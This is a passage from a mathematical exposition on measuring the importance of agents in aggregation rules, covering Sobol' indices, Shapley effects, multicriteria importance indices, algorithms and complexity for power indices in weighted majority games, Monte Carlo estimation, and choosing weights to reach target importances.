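where E[Y | xᵢ] is the average outcome for a given state of agent i. Prieur, in *Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis with Dependent Inputs*, explains it as the average share of the variance that disappears when one fixes the agent's state.

The total index starts from the opposite end. It is the average share of the variance that remains when one knows every state except agent i's:

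Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | x₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y).

In a roll call that tracks the remaining variance instead of the range of possible outcomes, the first-order index Sᵢ is the average amount by which agent i reduces that variance when it speaks first, and the total index Tᵢ is the average amount when it speaks last. If the states are independent, the first-order indices sum to at most 1 and the total indices to at least 1. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that this makes it harder to judge which of two inputs is more important.

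The statistician Art Owen (not the Guillermo Owen of the multilinear extension) proposed a solution in 2014. It averages the cuts over all speaking orders, as φ does. The result is the Shapley effect

Shᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / Var(Y),

where V(S) = Var(E[Y | x_S]) is the variance that the states of the agents in S explain together. The sum runs over all coalitions S without agent i. The remaining variance starts at Var(Y) and ends at zero, so the Shapley effects sum to one, for the same reason as φ. Owen proves that, for independent states, each agent's effect lies between its first-order and total indices.

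For the machine with two suppliers, f = x₁x₂², the first-order indices are 5/21 and 12/21, and the total indices are 9/21 and 16/21. With two agents, each agent's Shapley effect is the average of its first-order and total indices, which is 1/3 for supplier 1 and 2/3 for supplier 2. By this measure, supplier 2, which makes two of the three parts, is twice as important as supplier 1. Under φ, the values are 5/12 and 7/12.

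In the valve example, the variance of the outcome is (1 + 2ε)/12, and the average opening when the operator chooses x is (1 − ε)x + ε/2. These give the following values.

| | Operator | Safety system |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | (1 − ε)²/(1 + 2ε) | 3.2ε/(1 + 2ε) |
| Total index | (1 − 1.2ε)/(1 + 2ε) | (4ε − ε²)/(1 + 2ε) |
| Shapley effect | (1 − 1.6ε + 0.5ε²)/(1 + 2ε) | (3.6ε − 0.5ε²)/(1 + 2ε) |

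As ε approaches zero, all three measures approach 1 for the operator and 0 for the safety system.

Variance can also reverse the ranking given by φ in a less contrived case, the funding agency's score f = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, which combines a reviewer's grade with five project stages.

| | φ | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
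| Each stage | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

When states are uniform, high scores are already unlikely, and learning one stage's probability mostly rules out those scores. This reduces the score's variance by only 8% on average, compared with 25% for learning the reviewer's grade. An agency that wants to predict the score should ask for the grade first.

A stage's first-order and total indices differ widely because its effect depends on the other stages. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, argue that neither index handles these interactions adequately. The Shapley effect divides the joint contributions among the agents, but it is a single number and does not show how much of an agent's importance comes from interactions. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, therefore extend it to interactions between inputs.

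Variance shares have the drawback of not matching the weights in a weighted mean. An agent's φ and ψ̃ equal its weight there, but its share of the variance is proportional to the square of its weight. If one agent has weight 3/7 and four others have 1/7 each, the first agent's share is 9/13 ≈ 0.69, while its weight is about 0.43. Dividing a bonus by Shapley effects would therefore give that agent much more than its weight suggests.

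### Variance when states are correlated

Shapley effects still sum to one when the agents' states are correlated, as Bachoc notes in *Shapley effects*. The first-order Sobol' indices can then sum to more than one, and the total indices to less than one. For example, if two forecasts always agree and the outcome is their average, each forecast alone explains all the variance, so the first-order indices sum to 2. Neither forecast adds anything once the other is known, so the total indices sum to 0. Owen and Prieur (2017), in *On Shapley Value for Measuring Importance of Dependent Inputs*, recommend the Shapley value for dependent inputs because alternatives based on splitting the variance have conceptual and computational problems.

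In the tax committee where members 1 and 2 always propose the same rate, the Shapley effects of members 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, whereas member 3's importance under φ is 4/18.

But for the two identical forecasts, the Shapley effects are 1/2 each, so, like φ, they do not show that the second forecast is superfluous. The total index does show this, because it is zero for a forecast that adds nothing to the other.

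Correlation can also give a null agent a positive Shapley effect. Suppose a committee always adopts member 1's proposal, and an adviser whom it ignores always makes the same proposal as member 1. The adviser's Shapley effect is 1/2. This makes sense for predicting the committee's decision, since asking the adviser is as good as asking member 1. But it would mislead someone considering a bribe, because changing the adviser's proposal would not change the decision. For that purpose φ and ψ̃ are better, since both are zero for null agents under any distribution.

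### An index for decisions with several criteria

People often choose between alternatives such as cars or flats by scoring them on several criteria and combining the scores. *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui, 2019) proposes importance indices for these decisions that do not require the combining rule to be monotone, so the overall score may fall as the value of a criterion rises. A room's comfort, for instance, rises with temperature up to a point and then falls.

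In their model, each criterion has a finite number of levels, and a function v gives the value of every combination of levels. The signed index of criterion i is a weighted sum, over all combinations of the other criteria's levels, of the change in v when criterion i goes from its lowest level to its highest. If a of the other criteria are at their lowest level and b are at their highest, the weight is

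a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!

The weight is 1 if all the other criteria are at intermediate levels. If every criterion has only two levels, a + b = n − 1 and the weights are those of the Shapley value.

The absolute index uses the same weights but adds up the size of each change in v from one level to the next, whether v rises or falls. If v rises by 10 and then falls by 10 along criterion i, the signed change is 0 and the absolute change is 20. Grabisch and colleagues interpret the signed index as a trend and the absolute index as the amount of variation.

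Four axioms determine the signed index:

- **Linearity:** the index for a weighted sum of two value functions is the same weighted sum of their indices.
- **Invariance:** a criterion's importance stays the same if all its steps in v move one level along its scale, with the last step moving to the start.
- **Symmetry:** if v is 1 for a single combination and 0 for all others, the criteria at their highest level in that combination are equally important, and so are those at their lowest.
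- **Efficiency:** the indices sum to the total change in v over all moves that raise every criterion by one level at once.

Efficiency here does not mean that the importances sum to one. Grabisch and colleagues see no reason why they should, since the criteria are not dividing a fixed benefit.

The axiomatization of the absolute index keeps invariance and symmetry but requires linearity only for monotone value functions and non-negative weights. It adds the condition that a criterion's importance depends only on the size of its steps, not their direction. Two further axioms fix the scale by specifying how the indices of value functions with a single non-zero value add up.

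### The discomfort study

Grabisch and colleagues apply both indices to an example based on real data on thermal comfort. They use discomfort scores from 0 to 100 for the 27 combinations of humidity (0%, 50% or 100%), temperature (23, 25 or 28 °C) and air speed (0, 0.2 or 1 metre per second).

| | Humidity | Temperature | Air speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed index | 188.17 | 17.67 | 247.17 |
| Absolute index | 188.17 | 50.33 | 248.50 |
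| Absolute index divided by 4 | 47.0 | 12.6 | 62.1 |

The weights for each criterion sum to 4, so the last row gives the average variation in points of discomfort. Air speed matters most, followed by humidity, and temperature matters much less than either.

More humidity always increases discomfort, so its two indices are equal. Higher air speed also increases discomfort, except at 28 °C and 100% humidity, where discomfort falls from 85 to 83 as the air speed rises from 0.2 to 1 metre per second. Higher temperature can increase or decrease discomfort. Going from 23 to 28 °C raises it by 5 points at every humidity in still air, but lowers it by 10 to 17 points at the highest air speed. These increases and decreases partly cancel in the signed index.

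Grabisch and colleagues find the low importance of temperature slightly surprising and stress that it holds only between 23 and 28 °C. As with the valve, the measured importance depends on the choice of end points.

The interior values hardly matter in this study. Only one combination has all three criteria at their middle levels, and its discomfort score is 35. Changing this score would not affect any of the signed indices. The absolute indices would also stay the same for any score from 30 to 45, because each criterion's steps through this combination would still go in one direction and add up to the same total.

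The invariance axiom requires a step to count equally wherever it occurs on the criterion's scale. Together with the linearity axiom, this means that only the difference between the highest and lowest levels matters. A linear measure that gives more weight to the middle of the scale, such as Marichal and Mathonet's index, must therefore violate invariance.

For continuous scales, the absolute index becomes the average of |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the absolute rate at which the outcome changes with the agent's state. Under a monotone rule on [0,1]ⁿ, this average equals ψ̃ᵢ, so in the valve example the index is 1 − ε for the operator and 1 for the safety system, even though the formula uses interior states. The index is useful for rules whose outcome can both rise and fall as an agent's state increases, but it does not solve the problem of extreme states for aggregation functions.

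Grabisch and colleagues also suggest replacing the absolute value with other ways of measuring the size of a change. The square root of the average squared rate of change does take interior values into account, but it gives the safety system 1/√ε and the operator √(1 − ε), which are 10 and about 0.995 when ε = 0.01. Squaring gives extra weight to the steep rises near the ends, so this measure is even further from what usually happens.

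### Which measure suits which question

Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) observe that defining a coalition's worth differently gives many importance measures based on the Shapley value, and that the choice should depend on what the analyst wants to find out. For the valve with ε = 0.01, the answer varies greatly with the question.

| Question | Measure | Operator | Safety system |
|---|---|---|---|
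| How far could this agent move the outcome if it acted last? | ψ̃ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| How much does its announcement narrow the range of possible outcomes? | φ | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| How strongly does the outcome usually respond to its state? | Marichal and Mathonet's index | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| How much uncertainty disappears if we learn only its state? | First-order index | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| How much uncertainty remains if we know everything else? | Total index | 0.97 | 0.04 |
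| How much of the uncertainty should we attribute to it? | Shapley effect | 0.96 | 0.04 |

For questions about control, ψ̃ is still the right measure. The roll-call measure suits cases where guarantees matter more than likely outcomes, such as a budget that must cover every outcome still possible. The variance measures are better for forecasting, but they require a realistic distribution of states. If a rule's outcome can both rise and fall with an agent's state, the absolute index measures how much the outcome varies in total.

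Calculating both ψ̃ and Marichal and Mathonet's index can be useful. If an agent has a high ψ̃ but a low value of the other index, as the safety system does, its power lies mostly near the ends of its scale. Such an agent may seem unimportant in records of normal operation but still be able to cause a disaster.

The variance measures also respond more strongly than φ and ψ̃ to a change in how often an agent uses its power. Suppose the safety signal falls in the two override zones half the time instead of 2% of the time, still spread evenly within each zone. The safety system's φ then rises only from 0.505 to 0.625, while its Shapley effect rises from 0.04 to 0.58. Its ψ̃ stays at 1 because what it could do has not changed.

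## Computing the measures

The measures φ and ψ̃ are slow to compute from their definitions. The roll-call measure averages over all n! speaking orders, or 3,628,800 for ten agents, and each order needs an integral over the agents' states. The Shapley formula replaces these orders with 2ⁿ coalitions, or 1,024 for ten agents, and Kurz and colleagues consider this version better suited to computation. But the number of coalitions still doubles with every new agent, and each coalition range is an integral over the states of everyone outside the coalition. Evaluating an integral over nine states on a grid with ten values per state takes a billion points.

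If the states have only a few levels, the integrals become finite sums. Suppose five reviewers each choose one of six grades. There are 120 · 6⁵ = 933,120 combinations of an order and a set of grades. Computing the coalition ranges takes only 2 · 7⁵ = 33,614 evaluations of the rule, because each reviewer either belongs to the coalition or has one of six grades, and each range compares two outcomes. A computer can do this almost instantly, but with 20 reviewers the same method needs about 10¹⁷ evaluations. Larger systems therefore require either a rule whose structure simplifies the calculation or an approximation.

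### Products of powers

Kurz gives exact formulas for products of powers, f = x₁^α₁ · x₂^α₂ · … · xₙ^αₙ, where all exponents are positive. Let Λ be the product of all the numbers αⱼ + 1. A power xⱼ^αⱼ averages 1/(αⱼ + 1), so the last-mover measure is

ψ̃ᵢ = (αᵢ + 1)/Λ, and after normalising, ψᵢ = (αᵢ + 1)/(n + α₁ + … + αₙ).

The formula for the roll-call measure is longer:

φᵢ = [ (n − 1)! + αᵢ · Σ |T|! · (n − 1 − |T|)! · Π (αⱼ + 1) ] / (n! · Λ).

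Here T is the set of agents who speak after agent i. The sum runs over all coalitions T without agent i, and the product runs over the agents j in T. The term (n − 1)! is separate because the last speaker also removes any remaining range.

The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, but the factorials depend only on the size of T, so one can first add up the products for all coalitions of the same size. These totals are the elementary symmetric polynomials of the numbers αⱼ + 1, and using them reduces the sum to n terms.

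For x₁x₂²x₃³ and agent 1, the other agents' numbers are 3 and 4. The total is 1 for the empty coalition, 3 + 4 = 7 for coalitions of one, and 3 · 4 = 12 for the coalition of two. The factorials are 2, 1 and 2, so the sum is 2 · 1 + 1 · 7 + 2 · 12 = 33. Since n! · Λ = 6 · 24 = 144,

φ₁ = (2 + 1 · 33)/144 = 35/144,

which agrees with the earlier result.

To get the totals for every agent, multiply out one polynomial that includes them all:

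(1 + 2y)(1 + 3y)(1 + 4y) = 1 + 9y + 26y² + 24y³.

Dividing by 1 + 2y removes agent 1. The new coefficients are 1, then 9 − 2 · 1 = 7, then 26 − 2 · 7 = 12. Each division takes about n steps, so the calculation for all agents takes about n² steps.

There is also a form without factorials. As in Owen's diagonal formula, |T|! · (n − 1 − |T|)!/n! is the average of p^|T| · (1 − p)^(n−1−|T|) over all p from 0 to 1. Substituting this gives

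φᵢ = (1/Λ) · [ 1/n + αᵢ · ∫₀¹ Π (1 + αⱼp) dp ],

where the product runs over all agents except i. Suppose a machine has ten suppliers, one of which makes two parts while the others make one each, and every part has to work. The integral for the first supplier is that of (1 + p)⁹, which is 102.3, and Λ is 3 · 2⁹ = 1,536. Its importance is therefore (0.1 + 204.6)/1,536 ≈ 0.133, and each of the others gets about 0.096. The normalised last-mover values are 1/7 ≈ 0.143 and 2/21 ≈ 0.095.

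Both φ and ψ̃ are linear in the rule, so the formulas also cover sums and differences of such products. Suppose a machine needs one part from supplier 1 and, in addition, either one part from supplier 2 or two parts from supplier 3. It works with probability

f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃² − x₁x₂x₃².

| | Supplier 1 | Supplier 2 | Supplier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ for x₁x₂ | 12/24 | 12/24 | 0 |
| φ for x₁x₃² | 10/24 | 0 | 14/24 |
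| φ for x₁x₂x₃² | 7/24 | 7/24 | 10/24 |
| φ for the machine | 15/24 | 5/24 | 4/24 |

The last row is the sum of the first two rows minus the third. Supplier 3 is the least important because its two parts make a weaker alternative than supplier 2's single part. The drawback is that the number of products can grow exponentially with the number of ways a machine can work.

### Counting coalitions for weighted medians

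When the weighted median is unique, both φ and ψ̃ equal the Shapley-Shubik index of the corresponding weighted game. One can therefore compute them with the algorithms for yes-or-no voting, without evaluating integrals.

The standard method counts the coalitions of each size and total weight instead of listing them one by one. These counts are enough to compute the Shapley-Shubik index. *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* describes a recursion for computing them.

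Let c(t,w) be the number of coalitions with t members and total weight w, not including agent i. Start with c(0,0) = 1 for the empty coalition and 0 everywhere else. Then bring in the other agents one at a time. When agent j arrives, every existing coalition can either stay as it is or take in agent j, so

new c(t,w) = old c(t,w) + old c(t − 1, w − wⱼ).

The weighted median with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 corresponds to the game [5; 3,2,2,1,1]. To find the importance of the agent with weight 3, we count the coalitions of the other four agents by size and total weight, adding the agents one at a time in the order 2, 2, 1, 1. After we add the two agents with weight 2, there is one empty coalition, two one-member coalitions with weight 2, and one two-member coalition with weight 4. After we add all four agents, the counts of coalitions below the quota are as follows.

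| Members | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The agent has a swing when the coalition weighs at least 2 but less than 5. The last three columns contain two such coalitions with one member, six with two members and two with three members. With five agents, the Shapley-Shubik factors for these sizes are 1/20, 1/30 and 1/20, so the agent's importance is 2/20 + 6/30 + 2/20 = 0.4. The same method gives 7/30 ≈ 0.233 for each agent with weight 2 and 1/15 ≈ 0.067 for each agent with weight 1. The corresponding shares of the total weight are 0.333, 0.222 and 0.111.

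The table has about n rows and q columns, and each of the n − 1 other agents requires one pass through it, so the time for one agent grows as n²q. This is little work even for fairly large bodies. In their survey, Matsui and Matsui report a calculation for the US Electoral College, with 51 players and a quota of 270, that took a few minutes on a 1990s workstation. The formula that sums over orders would have required going through 51! ≈ 10⁶⁶ orders. California, with 54 of the 538 votes, has a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.108, and each state with 3 votes has an index of 0.0054.

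### Counting for all agents at once

Building a separate table for every agent takes time of order n³q. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) reduced this to n²q. One way to achieve this speed is to count the coalitions of all agents once and then take each agent out by subtraction, as was already done for products of powers.

Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, go further. Their method is easiest to follow for the Penrose-Banzhaf index, which does not need the sizes of the coalitions. The first step is to count all coalitions by weight, and the second is to add up these counts. For [5; 3,2,2,1,1] the results are:

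| Weight limit k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions with weight exactly k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Coalitions with weight at most k | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Call the last row g(k). To count only the coalitions without agent i, subtract those that contain it. Removing agent i from these leaves coalitions without agent i and with weight at most k − wᵢ, so the same problem comes back with a lower limit. Repeating the step gives the alternating sum

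g(k) − g(k − wᵢ) + g(k − 2wᵢ) − …,

which stops when the limit falls below zero.

For the agent with weight 3, there are g(4) − g(1) = 13 coalitions of the others with weight at most 4, and g(1) = 3 with weight at most 1. The difference is its number of swings, 10. For an agent with weight 2, the two numbers are 16 − 6 + 1 = 11 and 6 − 1 = 5, so it has 6 swings. The Penrose-Banzhaf indices are 10/16 and 6/16. (Kakimura and Terai divide by 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, so their values are half as large.)

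An alternating sum has only about q/wᵢ terms, and agents with equal weights share the same sum, so even if every weight from 1 to q − 1 occurs, the sums have only about q log q terms in total. The initial counts are the coefficients of the product of all the polynomials 1 + x^wⱼ, and computing them is equally fast. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying long polynomials, helps turn the sum back into a product.

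For the Shapley-Shubik index, a second variable records the size of each coalition, which multiplies the time by about n.

| Time for all agents | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|
| Separate table for each agent | n²q | n³q |
| Uno | nq | n²q |
| Kakimura and Terai | n + q log q | nq log q |

With 1,000 agents and a quota of a million, the method in the last row of the Shapley-Shubik column takes about a fiftieth of the work of the one above it, ignoring constant factors. All these figures assume that adding two large numbers takes one step. The counts can have about n binary digits, and Kakimura and Terai note that ordinary arithmetic on such numbers slows the calculation by a factor of about n.

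### Why large weights are a problem

These running times depend on the value of the quota, not on its number of digits. If shareholders own billions of shares, the table has billions of columns. Dividing all weights by a common factor makes the table smaller without changing the game, but rounding the weights may change the game. In an example from the survey by Matsui and Matsui, a weighted median has weights 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1. Any three agents have a majority, so each agent has an importance of 1/5. Rounding the smallest weight down to 0 makes the last agent null. With weights 10, 10, 10 and 1, the same rounding does not change the game, because the last agent is already null.

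Complexity theory gives good reason to believe that no method is fast for all weights. A problem is NP-complete if it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. #P-complete is the corresponding term for problems of counting such solutions. No one knows a fast general method for either kind of problem.

Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the Shapley-Shubik index of one agent in a weighted game is #P-complete. They start from the problem of counting the ways to choose integers from a list of m so that they sum to half the list's total. This problem remains #P-complete when all solutions contain the same number of integers, k. They make each integer the weight of one agent, add an agent with weight 1, and set the quota to half the original total plus 1. The new agent has a swing exactly when the agents ahead of it form a solution. Its index is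 therefore the number of solutions times k! · (n − k − 1)!/n!, where n = m + 1.

For the integers 4, 3, 2 and 1, the game is [6; 4,3,2,1,1]. The last agent's index is 1/15, and each solution contributes 2! · 2!/5! = 1/30, so there must be two solutions. These are 4 + 1 = 5 and 3 + 2 = 5. Any fast way to compute the index could therefore be used to count solutions quickly.

Prasad and Kelly proved in 1990 that the Penrose-Banzhaf index is #P-complete too. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) shows that the two results differ slightly. For any counting problem in #P, one can build a weighted game in which an agent's number of swings equals the number of solutions. The Shapley-Shubik index instead counts the orders in which the agent is the pivot, and this count cannot match every number of solutions. It can never be 7, for example, because with four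 or more agents each swing contributes |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! orders, which is always even, and with three or fewer agents there are at most six orders. One can still recover the number of solutions from the index, but only with an additional calculation.

Even yes-or-no questions about power can be hard to answer. Matsui and Matsui (1998) prove in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that it is NP-complete to decide whether the agent with the smallest weight has any power, and also whether the two agents with the largest weights have different power. Both results apply to both indices. However, it is easy to decide whether the heaviest and lightest agents have equal power. They do exactly when all agents are equivalent, which means that for some number k, the k lightest agents reach the quota and the k − 1 heaviest do not.

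Comparing two designs is harder still. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that, for either index, deciding in which of two weighted games an agent has more power is complete for PP, a class that contains NP. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) places the problem of changing an agent's power by adding players in the class NP^PP, which is at least as hard as PP.

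The results of Deng and Papadimitriou and of Matsui and Matsui carry over to weighted medians. In the games they construct, the total weight is odd and the quota is just over half of it, so each game corresponds to a weighted median rule with a unique median. Computing φ or ψ̃ for weighted medians is therefore as hard as computing the Shapley-Shubik index. Even deciding whether a committee could do without a member is NP-hard in general.

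These results describe the worst case, in which the weights have many digits, so they don't prevent computing the indices for a committee with weights below a thousand. If the weights are huge but there are few agents, a method by Klinz and Woeginger, which Kakimura and Terai cite, is useful because it takes time of order n² · 2^(n/2) whatever the weights are. For 40 agents this is about 1.7 billion steps, which is still practical.

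### Sampling roll calls

For a general rule, the usual approach is to simulate the roll call. Each simulation draws a random order of the agents and a random state for each agent, has the agents announce their states in that order, and records how much each announcement reduces the range of possible outcomes. An agent's average reduction over many simulations estimates its φ.

For the rule x₁x₂²x₃³, suppose the random order is 2, 3, 1 and agents 1, 2 and 3 have states 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The lowest possible outcome stays at 0 until agent 1's state is known. The highest falls from 1 to 0.64 after agent 2 and to about 0.467 after agent 3. Agent 1's state then fixes the outcome. The gap between the highest and lowest outcomes therefore shrinks by 0.36 with agent 2, about 0.173 with agent 3 and about 0.467 with agent 1.

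One simulation produces a cut for every agent. The range has length 1 at the start and 0 at the end, so only the n − 1 ranges in between require calculation. Each requires two evaluations of the rule, one for the highest possible outcome and one for the lowest, for a total of 2n − 2. The cuts in every simulation sum to 1, so the estimates also sum to 1.

The number of simulations follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of random numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. After m simulations, the probability that any of the n estimates is off by ε or more is at most

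2n · e^(−2mε²).

For ten agents, an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95%, this requires ln(400)/(2 · 0.01²) ≈ 30,000 simulations, or 540,000 evaluations of the rule. The number of simulations grows slowly with the number of agents, and 100 agents require about 41,000. But the number of simulations is inversely proportional to the square of the error, so an error of 0.001 with ten agents requires three million.

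Whether this is practical depends on how long the rule f takes to evaluate. 540,000 evaluations take nine minutes at a millisecond each, but more than a year if f is an engineering model that runs for a minute.

The bound is conservative because it uses the largest variance a cut could have. An agent's cut lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most φᵢ(1 − φᵢ), which is 0.09 for an agent with importance 0.1. If all ten agents are about equally important, roughly 7,000 simulations are enough for the same accuracy. In practice, one can estimate the variance from the simulations and stop when the error is small enough.

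The method works for any distribution of states. If the states are correlated, one can draw whole sets of them from past records instead of drawing each state separately. The rest of the program stays the same.

### Getting more from each simulation

Much of the randomness comes from an agent's place in the order. Under a product of ten states, for example, the first speaker cuts the range by 1/2 on average and the fifth by only 1/32. An agent that happens to speak first too often will seem more important than it is.

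In 1960, Mann and Shapley dealt with this by using simulation to estimate the power of states in the Electoral College. The survey by Matsui and Matsui describes the scheme that Mann and Shapley found effective and called cycling. Cycling puts all agents except one in a random order, goes through every rotation of this order, and inserts the remaining agent in every possible place. With five agents, one random order yields 20 orders, in which the inserted agent appears in each place equally often.

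This scheme treats one agent at a time. If evaluating the rule takes a lot of computation and the importance of every agent is needed, it is better to rotate the complete order. The simulation then uses the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and its three other rotations, such as 2, 3, 4, 1, and draws new states for each. Every agent speaks once in every place, and the number of evaluations per roll call stays the same. For the product of ten states, rotation reduces the variance per roll call from 0.040 to 0.017, so 2.4 times fewer simulations are needed. For a grant that requires all ten scores to reach 1/2, the factor is 1.35. Rotation doesn't help for a weighted mean, because every agent's cut always equals its weight.

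A second improvement uses the known ranking of the agents. In a weighted median, an agent with more weight is never less important than one with less, but random errors can reverse the order of their estimates. Suppose three agents with decreasing weights have estimates of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.32. Replacing the last two by their average gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which restores the order and keeps the sum. This procedure is called isotonic regression. Matsui and Matsui prove that, when the estimates come from counting pivots in random orders, it gives the most likely values that respect the known order. It is equally useful for other rules in which one agent is at least as desirable as another, since the corrected values are never further from the true ones in total squared error.

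Simulation also avoids the hardness results, but only partly, because it guarantees a small absolute error, such as 0.01, but not a small error relative to the value. Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that no fast method can always come within a fixed factor of an agent's true Shapley-Shubik index, unless NP-complete problems have fast methods too. Such a method would have to give exactly zero for a null agent and a positive number for any other, and telling null agents from others is NP-hard.

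### Small values and normalising

The simulation is simpler for the last-mover measure. It draws a state for every agent, sets each agent in turn to 1 and then to 0, and averages the differences in the outcome. This takes 2n evaluations for each set of states. Hoeffding's inequality applies here too, but it may not help much because the values of ψ̃ can be very small.

In a product of ten states, each agent's ψ̃ is 1/512 ≈ 0.002, so a guaranteed error of 0.01 is about five times the true value. Estimates of 0.01 for one agent and 0 for all the others would satisfy this guarantee, so after normalising, an agent's estimated share could be anything from 0 to 1, while the correct share is 1/10. Guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the true value would require about 79 million sets of states.

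In this case, the estimates are much more accurate than guaranteed. With 30,000 sets of states, the standard error of each ψ̃ is about 0.00004, or 2% of the true value, and normalising adds little error. But the relative error grows quickly with the number of agents.

| Agents in the product | True ψ̃ | Standard error after 30,000 samples, relative to ψ̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 · 10⁻³ | 2% |
| 20 | 1.9 · 10⁻⁶ | 9% |
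| 30 | 1.9 · 10⁻⁹ | 37% |
| 50 | 1.8 · 10⁻¹⁵ | 660% |

With 50 agents, nearly all of the average comes from a few rare samples in which almost all states are high. Most runs miss these samples and produce values that are far too low. The shares then depend mainly on which states happened to occur in the largest sample.

Sampling fails sooner for rules with jumps. Suppose an agency pays a grant only if all 20 reviewers give a score of at least 1/2. A reviewer can decide the outcome only when the other 19 scores are all high enough, which has probability 1/524,288. There is a 55% chance that no reviewer can decide the outcome in any of 30,000 random sets of scores. All the estimates are then zero, so they cannot be normalised. If a decisive case turns up, it usually involves a single reviewer, whose estimated share is then 1 instead of 1/20. The same number of roll calls estimates each reviewer's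 φ, which is also 1/20, with a standard error of only 0.0013.

A closed form, where one exists, avoids the problem. Otherwise, one can use importance sampling, which draws the decisive cases more often and gives each of them less weight. In the grant example, one can draw the scores so that each reaches 1/2 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.5, and multiply every decisive case by (0.5/0.95)¹⁹ to compensate. The relative standard error after 30,000 samples then falls from about 420% to 0.7%. For a product of states, one can draw each state x from the density 2x and divide by 2x for each of the other agents. Every sample then equals ψ̃ exactly.

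Importance sampling requires some idea of where the agents have influence. Favouring low scores by mistake makes decisive cases even rarer. Before normalising the estimates, it is worth checking that the total of the ψ̃ values is many times larger than its standard error and does not come from only a few samples.

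## Choosing weights to reach a target importance

Designers often know how much each agent should matter, perhaps because of its expertise, reliability or population, and need weights that produce these importances. In a weighted mean, each agent's importance equals its weight, so the target importances can be used directly as weights. For a product of powers, each agent's normalised last-mover measure is proportional to its exponent plus one, so exponents of 4, 2 and 1 give shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

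Target importances are harder to reach with the weighted median. People usually choose it to protect the outcome from extreme reports, but this protection limits the importances it can produce.

### Importances that a median can produce

Suppose there are three agents and no coalition holds exactly half of the weight. Either one agent has more than half and is a dictator, or any two agents outweigh the third. The only possible importances are therefore (1, 0, 0), in any order, and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the target is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the summed absolute error is 1/6 + 1/30 + 2/15 = 1/3 with equal importances and at least 1 with a dictator, so no choice of weights brings the error below 1/3.

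Using a quota other than one half does not help with this target. The additional importances it makes possible are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/2, 0), which miss the target by 1/3 and 0.4.

With up to five agents, weighted medians can produce only the following importances.

| Agents with any importance | Weights | Importances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 each |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 |
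| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/5 each |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.133, 0.133, 0.133 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.233, 0.233, 0.067, 0.067 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

The number of games to choose from grows quickly with the number of agents, but some targets still cannot be matched closely. Kurz (2012), in *On the inverse power index problem*, considers a target of 0.75 for one agent, 0.25 for another and nothing for the rest. He conjectures that the Shapley-Shubik index of every simple game misses this target by at least 1/3, however many agents there are. A computer search confirmed this for all simple games with up to 15 agents.

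### Averaging several medians

Any target is reachable if the outcome can be an average of several medians. Under a mixture of rules, each agent's importance is the same mixture of its importances under those rules. For the target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), one can use

f = 0.6 · median(x₁, x₂, x₃) + 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂.

The median contributes 0.2 to each agent's importance, and the other two terms add 0.3 for agent 1 and 0.1 for agent 2. Those two terms are also weighted medians, each with one agent as dictator.

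Kurz mentions that the design problem is easy for cooperative games in which a coalition can be worth any number. An average of medians corresponds to such a game, where each coalition is worth the total share of the medians it controls. In the example, agent 1 alone is worth 0.3 and agents 2 and 3 together are worth 0.7.

The drawback is that the terms with a dictator let extreme reports affect the result. Suppose three experts estimate a cost that could be between 0 and 100 million. They report 20, 22 and 24 million, except that one of them may enter 100 by mistake.

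| Who enters 100 | Plain median | Averaged medians | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Expert 1 | 24 | 46.6 | 61.4 |
| Expert 2 | 24 | 30.4 | 44.8 |
| Expert 3 | 22 | 21.4 | 36.6 |

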